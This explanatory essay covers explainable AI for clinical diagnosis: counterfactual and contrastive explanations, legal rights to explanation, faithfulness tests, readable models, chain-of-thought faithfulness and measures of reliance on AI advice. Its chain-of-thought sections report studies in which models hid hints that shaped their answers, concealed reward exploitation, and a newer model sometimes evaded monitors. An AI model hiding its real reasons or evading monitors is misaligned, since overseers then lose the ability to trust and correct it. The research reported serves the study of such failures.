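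Psychologists have compared counterfactuals with ordinary causal explanations, using a system that predicts whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. Some participants read that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer units, and others read that he was over it because he drank many. People who received counterfactuals reported more satisfaction and trust, but both kinds of explanation improved people's predictions of the system's answers about equally. Another experiment found that counterfactuals made people's own decisions about driving agree more with the system's recommendations, which is an improvement only when the recommendations are right.

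### Causes in the model and causes in the patient

"Why pneumonia?" can mean "why did the model answer pneumonia?" or "what is making this man ill?" Suppose he does have pneumonia and takes paracetamol. His temperature falls to 37.2°C, and the invented model now diagnoses heart failure, although his lungs are still infected. Lowering his temperature changed the model's output but did not treat the infection, because the fever is an effect of his illness and not its cause.

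Wachter and colleagues state that their counterfactuals describe only what a system "believes", which need not match reality. They mention somebody who thinks a man is more trustworthy because he is a Capricorn. That person may well trust him less if he had another star sign, but it doesn't follow that being a Capricorn makes people trustworthy.

Their method also treats the inputs as independent of each other. In the example, the man's temperature falls while his protein level stays at 120 mg/L, although an infection would usually raise both. The nearest counterfactual may therefore describe a patient who is unlikely to exist. Wachter and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and that people can use counterfactuals without one, for example to check their data for errors. They concede that a medical professional choosing a treatment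 might need counterfactuals from a proper causal model.

A diagnostic model can reasonably rely on the effects of a disease. Fever is good evidence of infection because infections cause it. But the physician needs to know whether that link holds in this patient. If he took paracetamol before the nurse measured his temperature, a normal reading is weak evidence against pneumonia. A model with no record of the paracetamol would treat the reading like any other.

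Feature attributions can't answer the question about the patient. LIME removes items from a copy of his record and measures how the model's output changes. This doesn't test what would happen to his lungs if something about him changed. An item can therefore receive the same score whether it causes pneumonia, results from it or merely tends to accompany it, provided that the model uses it in the same way.

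In a real example, CareNet's plot for a pneumonia patient lists having stopped smoking among its top items. This isn't evidence that quitting made the patient ill, or that starting again would help. A more accurate attribution method wouldn't change this, because it would only describe the model more accurately. To learn what causes the disease, or what would cure it, the physician needs evidence about patients, such as results from a clinical trial.

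### Reasons why a decision is good

A person can fully understand a decision and still think it is wrong. Miller defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. A physician who cites a treatment guideline may be justifying her choice of antibiotics even if she made it out of habit.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, use "justification" in a more specific sense, to mean the norms and values that guide how an institution uses a system. They argue that people affected by automated decisions need a justification as well as a description of how the system works. Their example is a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability. A jobseeker might know exactly how the system calculated her rating and still ask why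 the agency should use such ratings to decide what support she gets.

Kolářová and Schmude drafted two information sheets for this system. One sets out arguments for and against the claim that wrong classifications could harm jobseekers. The other lists the agency's stated ethical principles for developing the system. Kolářová and Schmude suggest that a further sheet could describe whether the agency met those principles in practice, which seems essential because an institution can publish principles without following them.

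The evidence in their position paper is mostly about acceptance. In one project they describe, community members helped choose the priorities of an algorithm for distributing donated food. They became more willing to accept its decisions, even when the food went somewhere else. But they had taken part in the design, so the result doesn't show that reading a justification would have the same effect. People may also accept a bad decision because the stated reasons sound good.

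Kolářová and Schmude think descriptions of how a system works may suit fields with objective right answers, such as medical imaging. Yet even a diagnostic model can contain a value judgment in the threshold at which it flags a patient. If a hospital considers a missed case of pneumonia four times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics, it should flag every patient whose probability p of pneumonia satisfies 4p > 1 − p, or p > 0.2. A patient with a probability of 0.3 is then flagged although he probably doesn't have pneumonia. The physician can't infer the norm behind this threshold from the fever and the cough medicine, but she has to know it to understand what the flag means.

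### What the law requires

When American lenders refuse credit, the rules of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require them to state the specific principal reasons, generally no more than four. They can't simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. An applicant might learn that her card balances were too high compared with her credit limits. The list of causes is short and selective, as Miller would recommend, but it doesn't include how much lower the balances would have had to be for approval.

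Lawyers in Europe disputed for years whether people had a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no such legally binding right. The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

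The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which data the company had used, because otherwise she could not effectively contest the decision. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system did not excuse the company from giving an explanation. If the company claimed that some information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which would decide how much CK could see.

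The Court added that the Austrian judges could find it sufficient for the company to explain how much the result would have changed if the data had been different. A counterfactual explanation may therefore satisfy the law, but it isn't required.

The judgment also contains something close to a contrastive explanation. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently rated her not creditworthy. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of any such difference. Her foil was the good rating that the company had led her to expect. However, the Court did not ask the company to show that its principles were good, so she has a right to an explanation but not to a justification in Kolářová and Schmude's sense.

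This right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it wouldn't normally cover a physician who weighs a model's advice before deciding for herself. But Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes an earlier ruling that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The GDPR right may therefore cover a model's advice if people follow it almost automatically. French law avoids this problem for public bodies by covering decisions based on an algorithm even when an official makes the final decision. Citizens can ask how, and how much, the algorithm contributed.

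The EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with a machine's help. Article 86 gives people the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, unless other EU law already gives them the same right.

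Articles 13 and 14 are closer to the physician's needs, because they concern the people who use high-risk systems. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret and appropriately use its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to "understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, remain aware of the danger of over-relying on it, and disregard its output when necessary. This resembles DARPA's goal that users know when a system will succeed and when it will fail. Neither article prescribes contrastive or counterfactual explanations, and a table of error rates might do more to meet Article 14 than either kind of explanation.

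These two articles do not apply yet. The EU postponed them when it amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments as reasons. According to a law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of products already subject to EU safety law. The second group would probably include a diagnostic model regulated as a medical device.

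The starting date of Article 86 is less certain because the article is in a different chapter of the Act. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amendments kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates. If Article 86 has no separate date, people can already ask for explanations of decisions made with high-risk systems, more than a year before the makers of those systems must design them so that users can interpret the output.

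## Whether the explanation reports how the answer was reached

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to learn the principles "actually applied" to her data. A company could instead give her sensible reasons that had nothing to do with its calculation, and she could not easily tell. Researchers distinguish between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the recommendation, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

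An explanation can have either quality without the other. Suppose a colleague suspected an infection when the breathless man arrived and ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. The order is in his record, and the model has learned that patients with such orders often have pneumonia. It gives pneumonia a probability of 0.71, mainly because of the order. The physician might see either of these explanations:

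- Pneumonia, because he has a fever and a recent cough.
- Pneumonia, because somebody ordered a blood culture.

The explanation about the fever is plausible but unfaithful. The one about the blood culture is faithful, but it would hardly convince a physician, because an order for a test is not a symptom. It is still more useful, because it shows her that the model is largely repeating her colleague's suspicion and shouldn't count as an independent opinion. If she saw only the explanation about the fever, she could confirm that the patient has a fever and a cough and wrongly conclude that she had checked the model's reasoning.

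In *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), Bove, Laugel and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation can lead people to trust a system without good grounds, or to reject it. They want developers to assess faithfulness before any other quality of an explanation, partly because developers can do this without recruiting users. Faithfulness may matter less when a person can check the answer itself, but a physician in an emergency department often can't.

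### Changing the inputs or the model

The most direct test is to change the inputs that an explanation names and see whether the output changes. A developer could delete the fever and the cough medicine from the man's record and run the model again. If the probability of pneumonia fell only from 0.71 to 0.68, but deleting the blood culture lowered it to 0.35, the explanation about the fever would have failed the test.

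This test can mislead when any one of several inputs is enough to produce the answer. Suppose a model answers pneumonia whenever a patient has either a fever or a high protein level, and the man has both. Deleting only one doesn't change the answer, because the other still produces it. The developer would have to delete both to discover that they matter, and a model with only 20 inputs has more than a million combinations to try. Some deletions also create records unlike any real patient's, and the model may behave oddly on those.

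In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing heat maps by changing the model instead. A network's weights encode everything it learned in training, so a map that reports how the network reached its answer should depend on them. One common explanation is the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to each input. For the simple model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, sometimes throughout the network and sometimes in a single layer, and compared the new maps with the originals.

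*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that the maps produced by two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, hardly depended on the network's weights. The review also describes a companion test, in which researchers shuffle the labels on the training images, retrain the network and check whether its maps differ. A network trained on shuffled labels has learned nothing true about what the images show, so its maps should look different.

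A map can fail these tests and still look convincing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) gives the example of an edge detector, whose output can be coherent but unrelated to the model's decision. On a chest X-ray, it would trace the ribs, the heart and perhaps the border of an infected patch. A physician could easily believe that the network had based its decision on the right area, even if the network's weights were random.

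The findings about particular methods are less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. The researchers built images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. A good map should highlight only the object that the network was trained to name. Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed this version of the test, so the researchers saw no reason to prefer either on these grounds.

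Developers sometimes read too much into passing the randomisation test, which checks whether an explanation changes when the model's weights are randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applies the test to its own classifier and takes the large changes in the maps as a sign that they highlight what the model sees. But a map could change with the weights and still misrepresent what they do, so the test can only expose methods that ignore the model.

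Two faithful explanations may disagree. Bove and colleagues point out that LIME and SHAP, another feature attribution method, rest on different assumptions and so can rank the same patient's inputs differently even when both work correctly. LIME also relies on randomly altered copies of the record, so running it twice can produce different charts for the same man, and a physician who saw both would reasonably wonder which to believe.

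### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that the problem lies in explaining such models at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation made after the fact is a second, simpler model that imitates the black box.
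2. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it and throw the black box away. An imitation of a model that people still need must therefore be wrong in some cases.
3. Users don't know which cases those are, so they can't trust the explanation, and so they can't trust the black box either.
4. A model that people can read as it stands supplies its own explanation, which is faithful to what it computes.
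5. Readable models need not be less accurate.

She concludes that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions.

An imitation can also match a model's output by following a different rule. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied, so an imitation could match such a model fairly well with a rule about race. The explanation would then be that the model predicted a man's arrest because he is black, although the model has no information about his race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it claimed that COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, depends on race.

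Rudin also uses COMPAS as evidence about accuracy. It needs more than 130 inputs, but she reports that a model with three short rules about age and past crimes predicts arrests equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that different algorithms varied in performance by at most 1%. The large improvements came from using the results to find and correct errors in the data. She calls DARPA's notional graph of accuracy against explainability "fictional".

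Readable models also let users see which factors are left out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves. Rudin suspects that many don't know this, though they could see it in a transparent model. Likewise, if the physician found no entry for swollen ankles in a readable model, she would know that she had to weigh them herself.

### Where the argument can be resisted

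The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for imitations, but other explanations can be incomplete without being false. For example, the invented model with two inputs would have diagnosed heart failure if the man's temperature had been 37.2°C. That statement is true, and anyone who can run the model can confirm it, but it doesn't describe the model fully enough to replace it. Rudin would presumably reply that such explanations leave out too much. She shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for a Siberian husky and one of the evidence for a flute. They look almost the same, so they show which parts of the photograph the network used but not why it chose the dog.

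Bove and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it meets the mathematical objective its designers set, so they treat methods defined by an explicit formula as faithful by design. This seems too generous, because Guided Backpropagation also follows a fixed rule, and following it correctly doesn't guarantee that the resulting map depends on what the network has learned.

The philosopher John Zerilli sets a lower standard, according to *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022). He thinks an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict a system's outputs much better than chance, and no worse than human explanations let them predict human decisions. But the imitation that used race would meet this standard even though it names an input the model never had. It would also tend to fail for unusual people, such as an old man with no convictions who belongs to a group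 with a high arrest rate, and these are the cases in which a judge most needs to know what the model relied on.

Rudin's claim about accuracy matters most in practice. She makes it chiefly for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as ages and counts of past crimes. She concedes that readability is much harder to define for images, though she thinks developers can build in some of it without losing accuracy. She also accepts that some high-stakes task might need a black box, but says she has never encountered such a task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision "unless absolutely necessary". That rule seems right for a hospital choosing between a short scoring table and an equally accurate neural network. It is less helpful to a hospital that wants a program to read physicians' free-text notes, because the large language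 models that do this best are far too complicated for people to follow.

### Reasoning that a language model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. For the breathless man, a model might discuss the fever, the ankles and the amlodipine, then conclude that he has pneumonia. But like any written rationale, this text may leave out something that influenced the answer.

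Researchers can test a model's written reasoning much as they test other explanations. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If corrupting the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't need that reasoning. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly between tasks.

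Another approach is to look for contradictions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, giving a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be what determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used contradictions like these, which can be found without planting a cue. It found that models trained to reason at length before answering were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

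The best-known test does plant a cue. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used it in a 2025 study called *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. Young, who later adapted the method, describes the study and gives his own version of the procedure:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular option.
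3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to that option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers for which it does.

Young reports that Anthropic's researchers added six kinds of hint to questions from two standard tests of academic knowledge. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer than faithful ones, so a physician can't assume that a long rationale is complete. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved faithfulness modestly, but the gains levelled off. In another experiment, models trained to exploit hints for rewards mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

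Young tested 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are publicly available. He used 498 questions and always hinted at a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful. The kind of hint mattered a lot, and so did the method of deciding what counts as an acknowledgement:

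| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, with a keyword search and then three other models as judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
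| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor's opinion is the most revealing. The keyword search counted any chain of thought with a phrase such as "the professor believes", while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Many chains of thought therefore probably mentioned the professor but presented the answer as if the model had worked it out independently.

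The physician faces this risk because a contrastive explanation needs her own diagnosis as its foil, so she may have to enter "heart failure" before the model answers. If her entry influences the model's answer, she could get her own opinion back with new medical reasons and mistake it for confirmation. Young's models were answering exam questions, so his figures don't show how often this would happen in a hospital. A developer could measure it by running the model on the same patients with and without the physician's diagnosis.

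Young's percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest, partly because he compared automated judges with each other but not with human readers. His rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for a model of the same name. He suggests that the difference may be due to his more explicit hints, his judge's broader definition and possible changes to the model between the studies. So we can compare hints or models within one study, but we can't conclude from the two studies that chains of thought became twice as faithful in a year.

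People who use these models often see only the final answer. A rough keyword count found references to the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, but he instructed the models to select exactly one answer, which gave them little reason to discuss anything else. Whatever the cause, a physician who sees only the final answer may miss an influence that the chain of thought would have revealed.

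### A record that is becoming less informative

AI companies read chains of thought for a different purpose, to catch models misbehaving. They therefore care about monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), quoting earlier work, defines this as how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. A chain of thought can be useful for this without being completely faithful, since it might omit half of what influenced an answer but still mention a plan to delete someone's files.

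Monitorability has been falling in OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying technical document, which calls the decrease "substantial". Astra could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to, and OpenAI later found that Astra's successor was better at this in some tests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI stressed that its findings came largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

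OpenAI's research of November 2026 suggests that the decline will continue. The company used two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without a written chain of thought, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text also reasoned better without a chain of thought, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that its models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

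Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until no person could follow a model's reasoning steps.

Training can also make a chain of thought more monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a further stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, measured by mutual information, the amount by which reading the text reduces uncertainty about what the model will answer. This improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose chains of thought had become less monitorable, for example because earlier training had compressed the text. The result is encouraging,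 but a text can predict an answer very well and still leave out the professor's hint that caused it.

None of these tests measured whether a model gave its true reasons for a diagnosis, but their results make it unwise for a hospital to assume that a newer, more accurate language model will also be more transparent about how it reached its answer.

### People also invent their reasons

Requiring a machine's explanation to report accurately how it reached its answer may seem to set a standard that no physician meets. If a colleague tells a physician that a patient has pneumonia because of his fever, she can't inspect the colleague's brain either. Zerilli and colleagues argue that people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, so demanding complete accuracy from machines would be a double standard. Peters calls this the equal opacity argument.

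In experiments on "choice blindness" by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the pictures and asked them to justify choosing the face they had rejected. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

Peters accepts these results but thinks they leave out how giving a reason affects later behaviour. When people give a reason, they commit themselves to it, because others will criticise them if they act inconsistently. In follow-up studies, participants who saw the same faces again tended to choose the one they had defended. In another study, researchers misled people about which political views they had expressed. Many adopted the false view, and the change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had argued for it. A reason that someone invented can therefore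 come to guide their later decisions. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, whatever her actual motive, will tend to apply that rule to others.

A program such as LIME has no such effect on the model it explains. If LIME's output wrongly shows that a model relies on age, the model will go on using whatever it used before, and the explanation will stay wrong until a person corrects it. Peters adds that people who hear human-sounding reasons from a machine will probably assume it is committed to them, as a person would usually be, and so trust it more than they should.

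He argues only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than a machine's, and he knows of no study that has compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. His evidence also concerns consistency rather than good judgment, since the participants were sticking to a choice that an experimenter had foisted on them. And the physician has to decide about one patient now. If her colleague invented the reason about the fever, she still doesn't know what led him to diagnose pneumonia today, even if he resolves to treat fever as important next week.

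The contrast is also less sharp for language models than for the separate explanation programs that Peters had in mind. A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer, and the experiments with corrupted reasoning show that the text can affect the answer, at least on some tasks. Bakker and Anwar's training strengthens this connection, but the connection holds only within a single answer. A language model may write that swollen ankles mean little in a patient on amlodipine and have no record of it when the next patient arrives, whereas a colleague who tells the physician the same thing can expect her to object if he forgets it with the next patient.

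## Following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong

A physician who knows exactly how a model diagnosed pneumonia still has to decide whether to treat the patient for it. Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system, but trust is an attitude that can differ from reliance, which is whether people act on the system's advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who doesn't trust her adviser but follows his advice because it still seems the best option. She could also trust him in general but reject one suggestion that looks wrong.

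Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting and relying on an AI system followed its recommendations more often. But the correlation was 0.43, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

To measure reliance directly, Schemmer and colleagues ask a person for an answer, show her the machine's advice and let her answer again. They then calculate two rates:

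- Relative AI reliance: when her first answer was wrong and the advice was right, how often did she adopt the advice?
- Relative self-reliance: when her first answer was right and the advice was wrong, how often did she keep her answer?

They leave out cases where the person and the machine agreed from the start, because her final answer then doesn't show whether the advice influenced her.

The rate at which people adopt right advice has to be read alongside the rate at which they reject wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, participants adopted right advice 30% of the time and kept a right answer against wrong advice 72% of the time. Wrong advice therefore changed their answers 28% of the time, almost as often as right advice did. Participants were mostly reluctant to change their minds, whatever the advice, so the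 72% is weak evidence for the researchers' view that people could recognise wrong advice.

### What it takes to beat the machine

Suppose that the physician and the model each diagnose 100 patients. Both are right about s of them, only the model is right about a, and only the physician is right about b. They are both wrong about the rest. When they agree, she keeps the shared answer. When they disagree, she adopts right advice at rate p, and wrong advice misleads her at rate q. Her number of correct final diagnoses is then

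s + ap + b(1 − q)

The model alone would get s + a right, so she improves on it only if

b(1 − q) > a(1 − p)

The left side is the number of patients for whom she corrects the model's mistake, and the right side is the number for whom she rejects a correct diagnosis.

Suppose that, of 100 patients, the physician and the model are both right about s = 60, only the model is right about a = 20, only the physician is right about b = 10, and neither is right about the remaining 10. Working alone, the physician is right about 70 patients and the model about 80. Together they can be right about at most 90.

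| What she sees | p | q | Right advice adopted, of 20 | Right answers kept, of 10 | Correct, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | 0.90 | 0.70 | 18 | 3 | 81 |
| With a merely persuasive explanation | 0.95 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 | 80 |
| With an explanation that helps her tell right from wrong | 0.90 | 0.30 | 18 | 7 | 85 |

The persuasive explanation corrects her decision on one patient but leads her to get two others wrong, so she does no better than the model alone. She was already accepting most of the model's correct advice, so convincing her more often could help only a little.

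If she can't tell right advice from wrong at all, p and q equal the same rate, r, and the formula becomes s + b + r(a − b). This always lies between her own accuracy and the model's. Making her generally more trusting or more sceptical changes r, but it can't make the pair more accurate than the better of the two. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, reach a similar conclusion for yes-or-no decisions in which people see the advice before forming their own answer. If a machine is right 70% of the time, someone who follows a random 70% of its advice will be right only 58% of the time.

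The choice of measure can hide this problem. An older measure counts all right advice that people end up following, including advice they already agreed with. By that measure, the physician who sees only the recommendation follows right advice in 78 of 80 cases (97.5%), but she adopts it in only 90% of the cases where it could change her answer. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used the older measure and ten used the rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. The other two used a scheme that keeps all eight combinations of right and wrong answers separate.

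A single score for appropriate reliance can also rise when explanations simply persuade people to follow more advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised this score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. Most of the advice was right, so people could improve their score just by following more of it.

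Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people who answer before seeing the advice may cling to their first answer, and that many real decisions don't include a separate judgment beforehand. The rates from experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore understate how readily a physician would accept a diagnosis already on her screen.

### When the machine is much better

Now suppose that a new model is right about 93 patients while the physician is still right about 70. Both are right about 68 patients (s = 68), only the model is right about 25 (a = 25), and only the physician is right about 2 (b = 2). The ceiling is 95, so she can add at most two correct diagnoses to the model's 93.

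Even if wrong advice never misled her, she would have to adopt more than 92% of the right advice to improve on the model. The explanation that produced 85 correct diagnoses in the earlier example, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, would now produce 91.9 on average, which is worse than the model alone. The merely persuasive explanation would do just as well.

For decisions with two options, Schoeffer and colleagues derive how much of a machine's advice a person must follow to have any chance of being more accurate than the machine. She must follow more than 40% if the machine is right 70% of the time, and more than 80% if it is right 90% of the time. Otherwise, she will reject at least as much correct advice as wrong advice.

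These figures treat all mistakes as equally bad. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the physician corrects 1.4 of the new model's mistakes per 100 patients and introduces 2.5 of her own. Her involvement would still be worthwhile if the mistakes she corrected were on average twice as harmful as those she introduced.

### Seven clinical studies

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call b(1 − q) > a(1 − p) "human correction" and the matching condition for improving on the person alone, ap > bq, "algorithmic correction". They prove that, if people keep any answer they share with the machine, complementarity occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the machine is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough, because it can be rearranged as ap − bq > a − b, and a − b is then positive, so algorithmic correction follows.

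They applied this to seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a machine's advice and then made a final diagnosis. Their published counts give these rates:

| Task | Clinician alone | Machine alone | Final decision | Right advice adopted (p) | Misled by wrong advice (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
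| Risk of gut bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

Only the last three achieved complementarity. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians and human correction failed. Wrong advice rarely misled these clinicians, but they rejected most of the right advice. They would have made more correct diagnoses by following the machine every time. Campagner and colleagues suspect a "dominance trap", in which a strong machine discourages people from correcting it, but the counts suggest that the problem was too little reliance on the machine.

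In the ulcerative colitis study, the group achieved complementarity while rejecting about two-thirds of the right advice. Whether this is appropriate reliance depends on the definition. Campagner and colleagues require people to accept most right advice and reject most wrong advice, so the group failed their test. Schemmer and colleagues would count the group's reliance as appropriate, because they define appropriate reliance as whatever makes the pair more accurate than either alone. The physician with the new model passes Campagner's test, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, but the resulting diagnoses are less accurate than the model's own.

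The seven studies illustrate the theory but are not a controlled test of it. Five of them used simulated AI systems. Clinicians sometimes changed their answer even when the machine agreed with it, especially with the spinal X-rays, so the simple formula does not exactly reproduce every final figure. Campagner and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for such changes.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

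A person can lose accuracy by following the machine too often, too rarely, or at about the right rate but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these losses by comparing her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how likely each answer is to be right.

In the original example, the physician who sees only the recommendation follows the model in 25 of 30 disagreements, 18 times when it is right and 7 times when it is wrong. If the available information is enough to settle every disagreement, an ideal decision-maker would get 90 patients right. If she also had to follow the model 25 times, she would accept all 20 right recommendations and 5 wrong ones, and get 85 patients right. The drop from 90 to 85 is the reliance loss. The physician gets only 81 right, and the further drop of 4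 is the discrimination loss, which comes from choosing the wrong cases in which to follow the model.

In an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations did not significantly improve their answers, and Bansal's team suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reinterpreted this result by separating how often people followed the advice from whether they followed it on the right questions. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should show people when a machine's recommendations tend to be right, instead of only describing the rule that produced them, as LIME does.

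But the split doesn't always identify the remedy. With the explanation that has p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the physician follows the model 21 times instead of 25. By this accounting, her discrimination loss is still 4 and the whole improvement comes from a smaller reliance loss. Yet persuading her to follow the model less often, without helping her tell the cases apart, would have lowered her score from 81 to about 79. A general warning may therefore be the wrong remedy even when the measured problem is over-reliance.

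### What an explanation can add

Most explanations contain no new evidence about the patient. The model computes its recommendation from his record, and a program computes the explanation from the record and the recommendation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that such an explanation is worthless to an ideal reasoner who already has the record. Let R be the best average score that such a reasoner can achieve with given information. Then

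R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

where X is what she knows about the case, Ŷ is the recommendation and Z is the explanation. Since Z depends only on X and Ŷ, it can't tell her anything about the disease that they don't. If X includes everything the model used, even the recommendation adds nothing.

This kind of explanation can therefore help only people with limited time or skill, which includes every physician. A physician can't read a long record in full during an emergency visit, so a chart that draws her attention to the cough medicine may help her even though it was already in the record. A rational person may also accept advice less accurate than her own judgment if working out the answer would take too much effort, as Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) show in *When Thinking Pays Off*.

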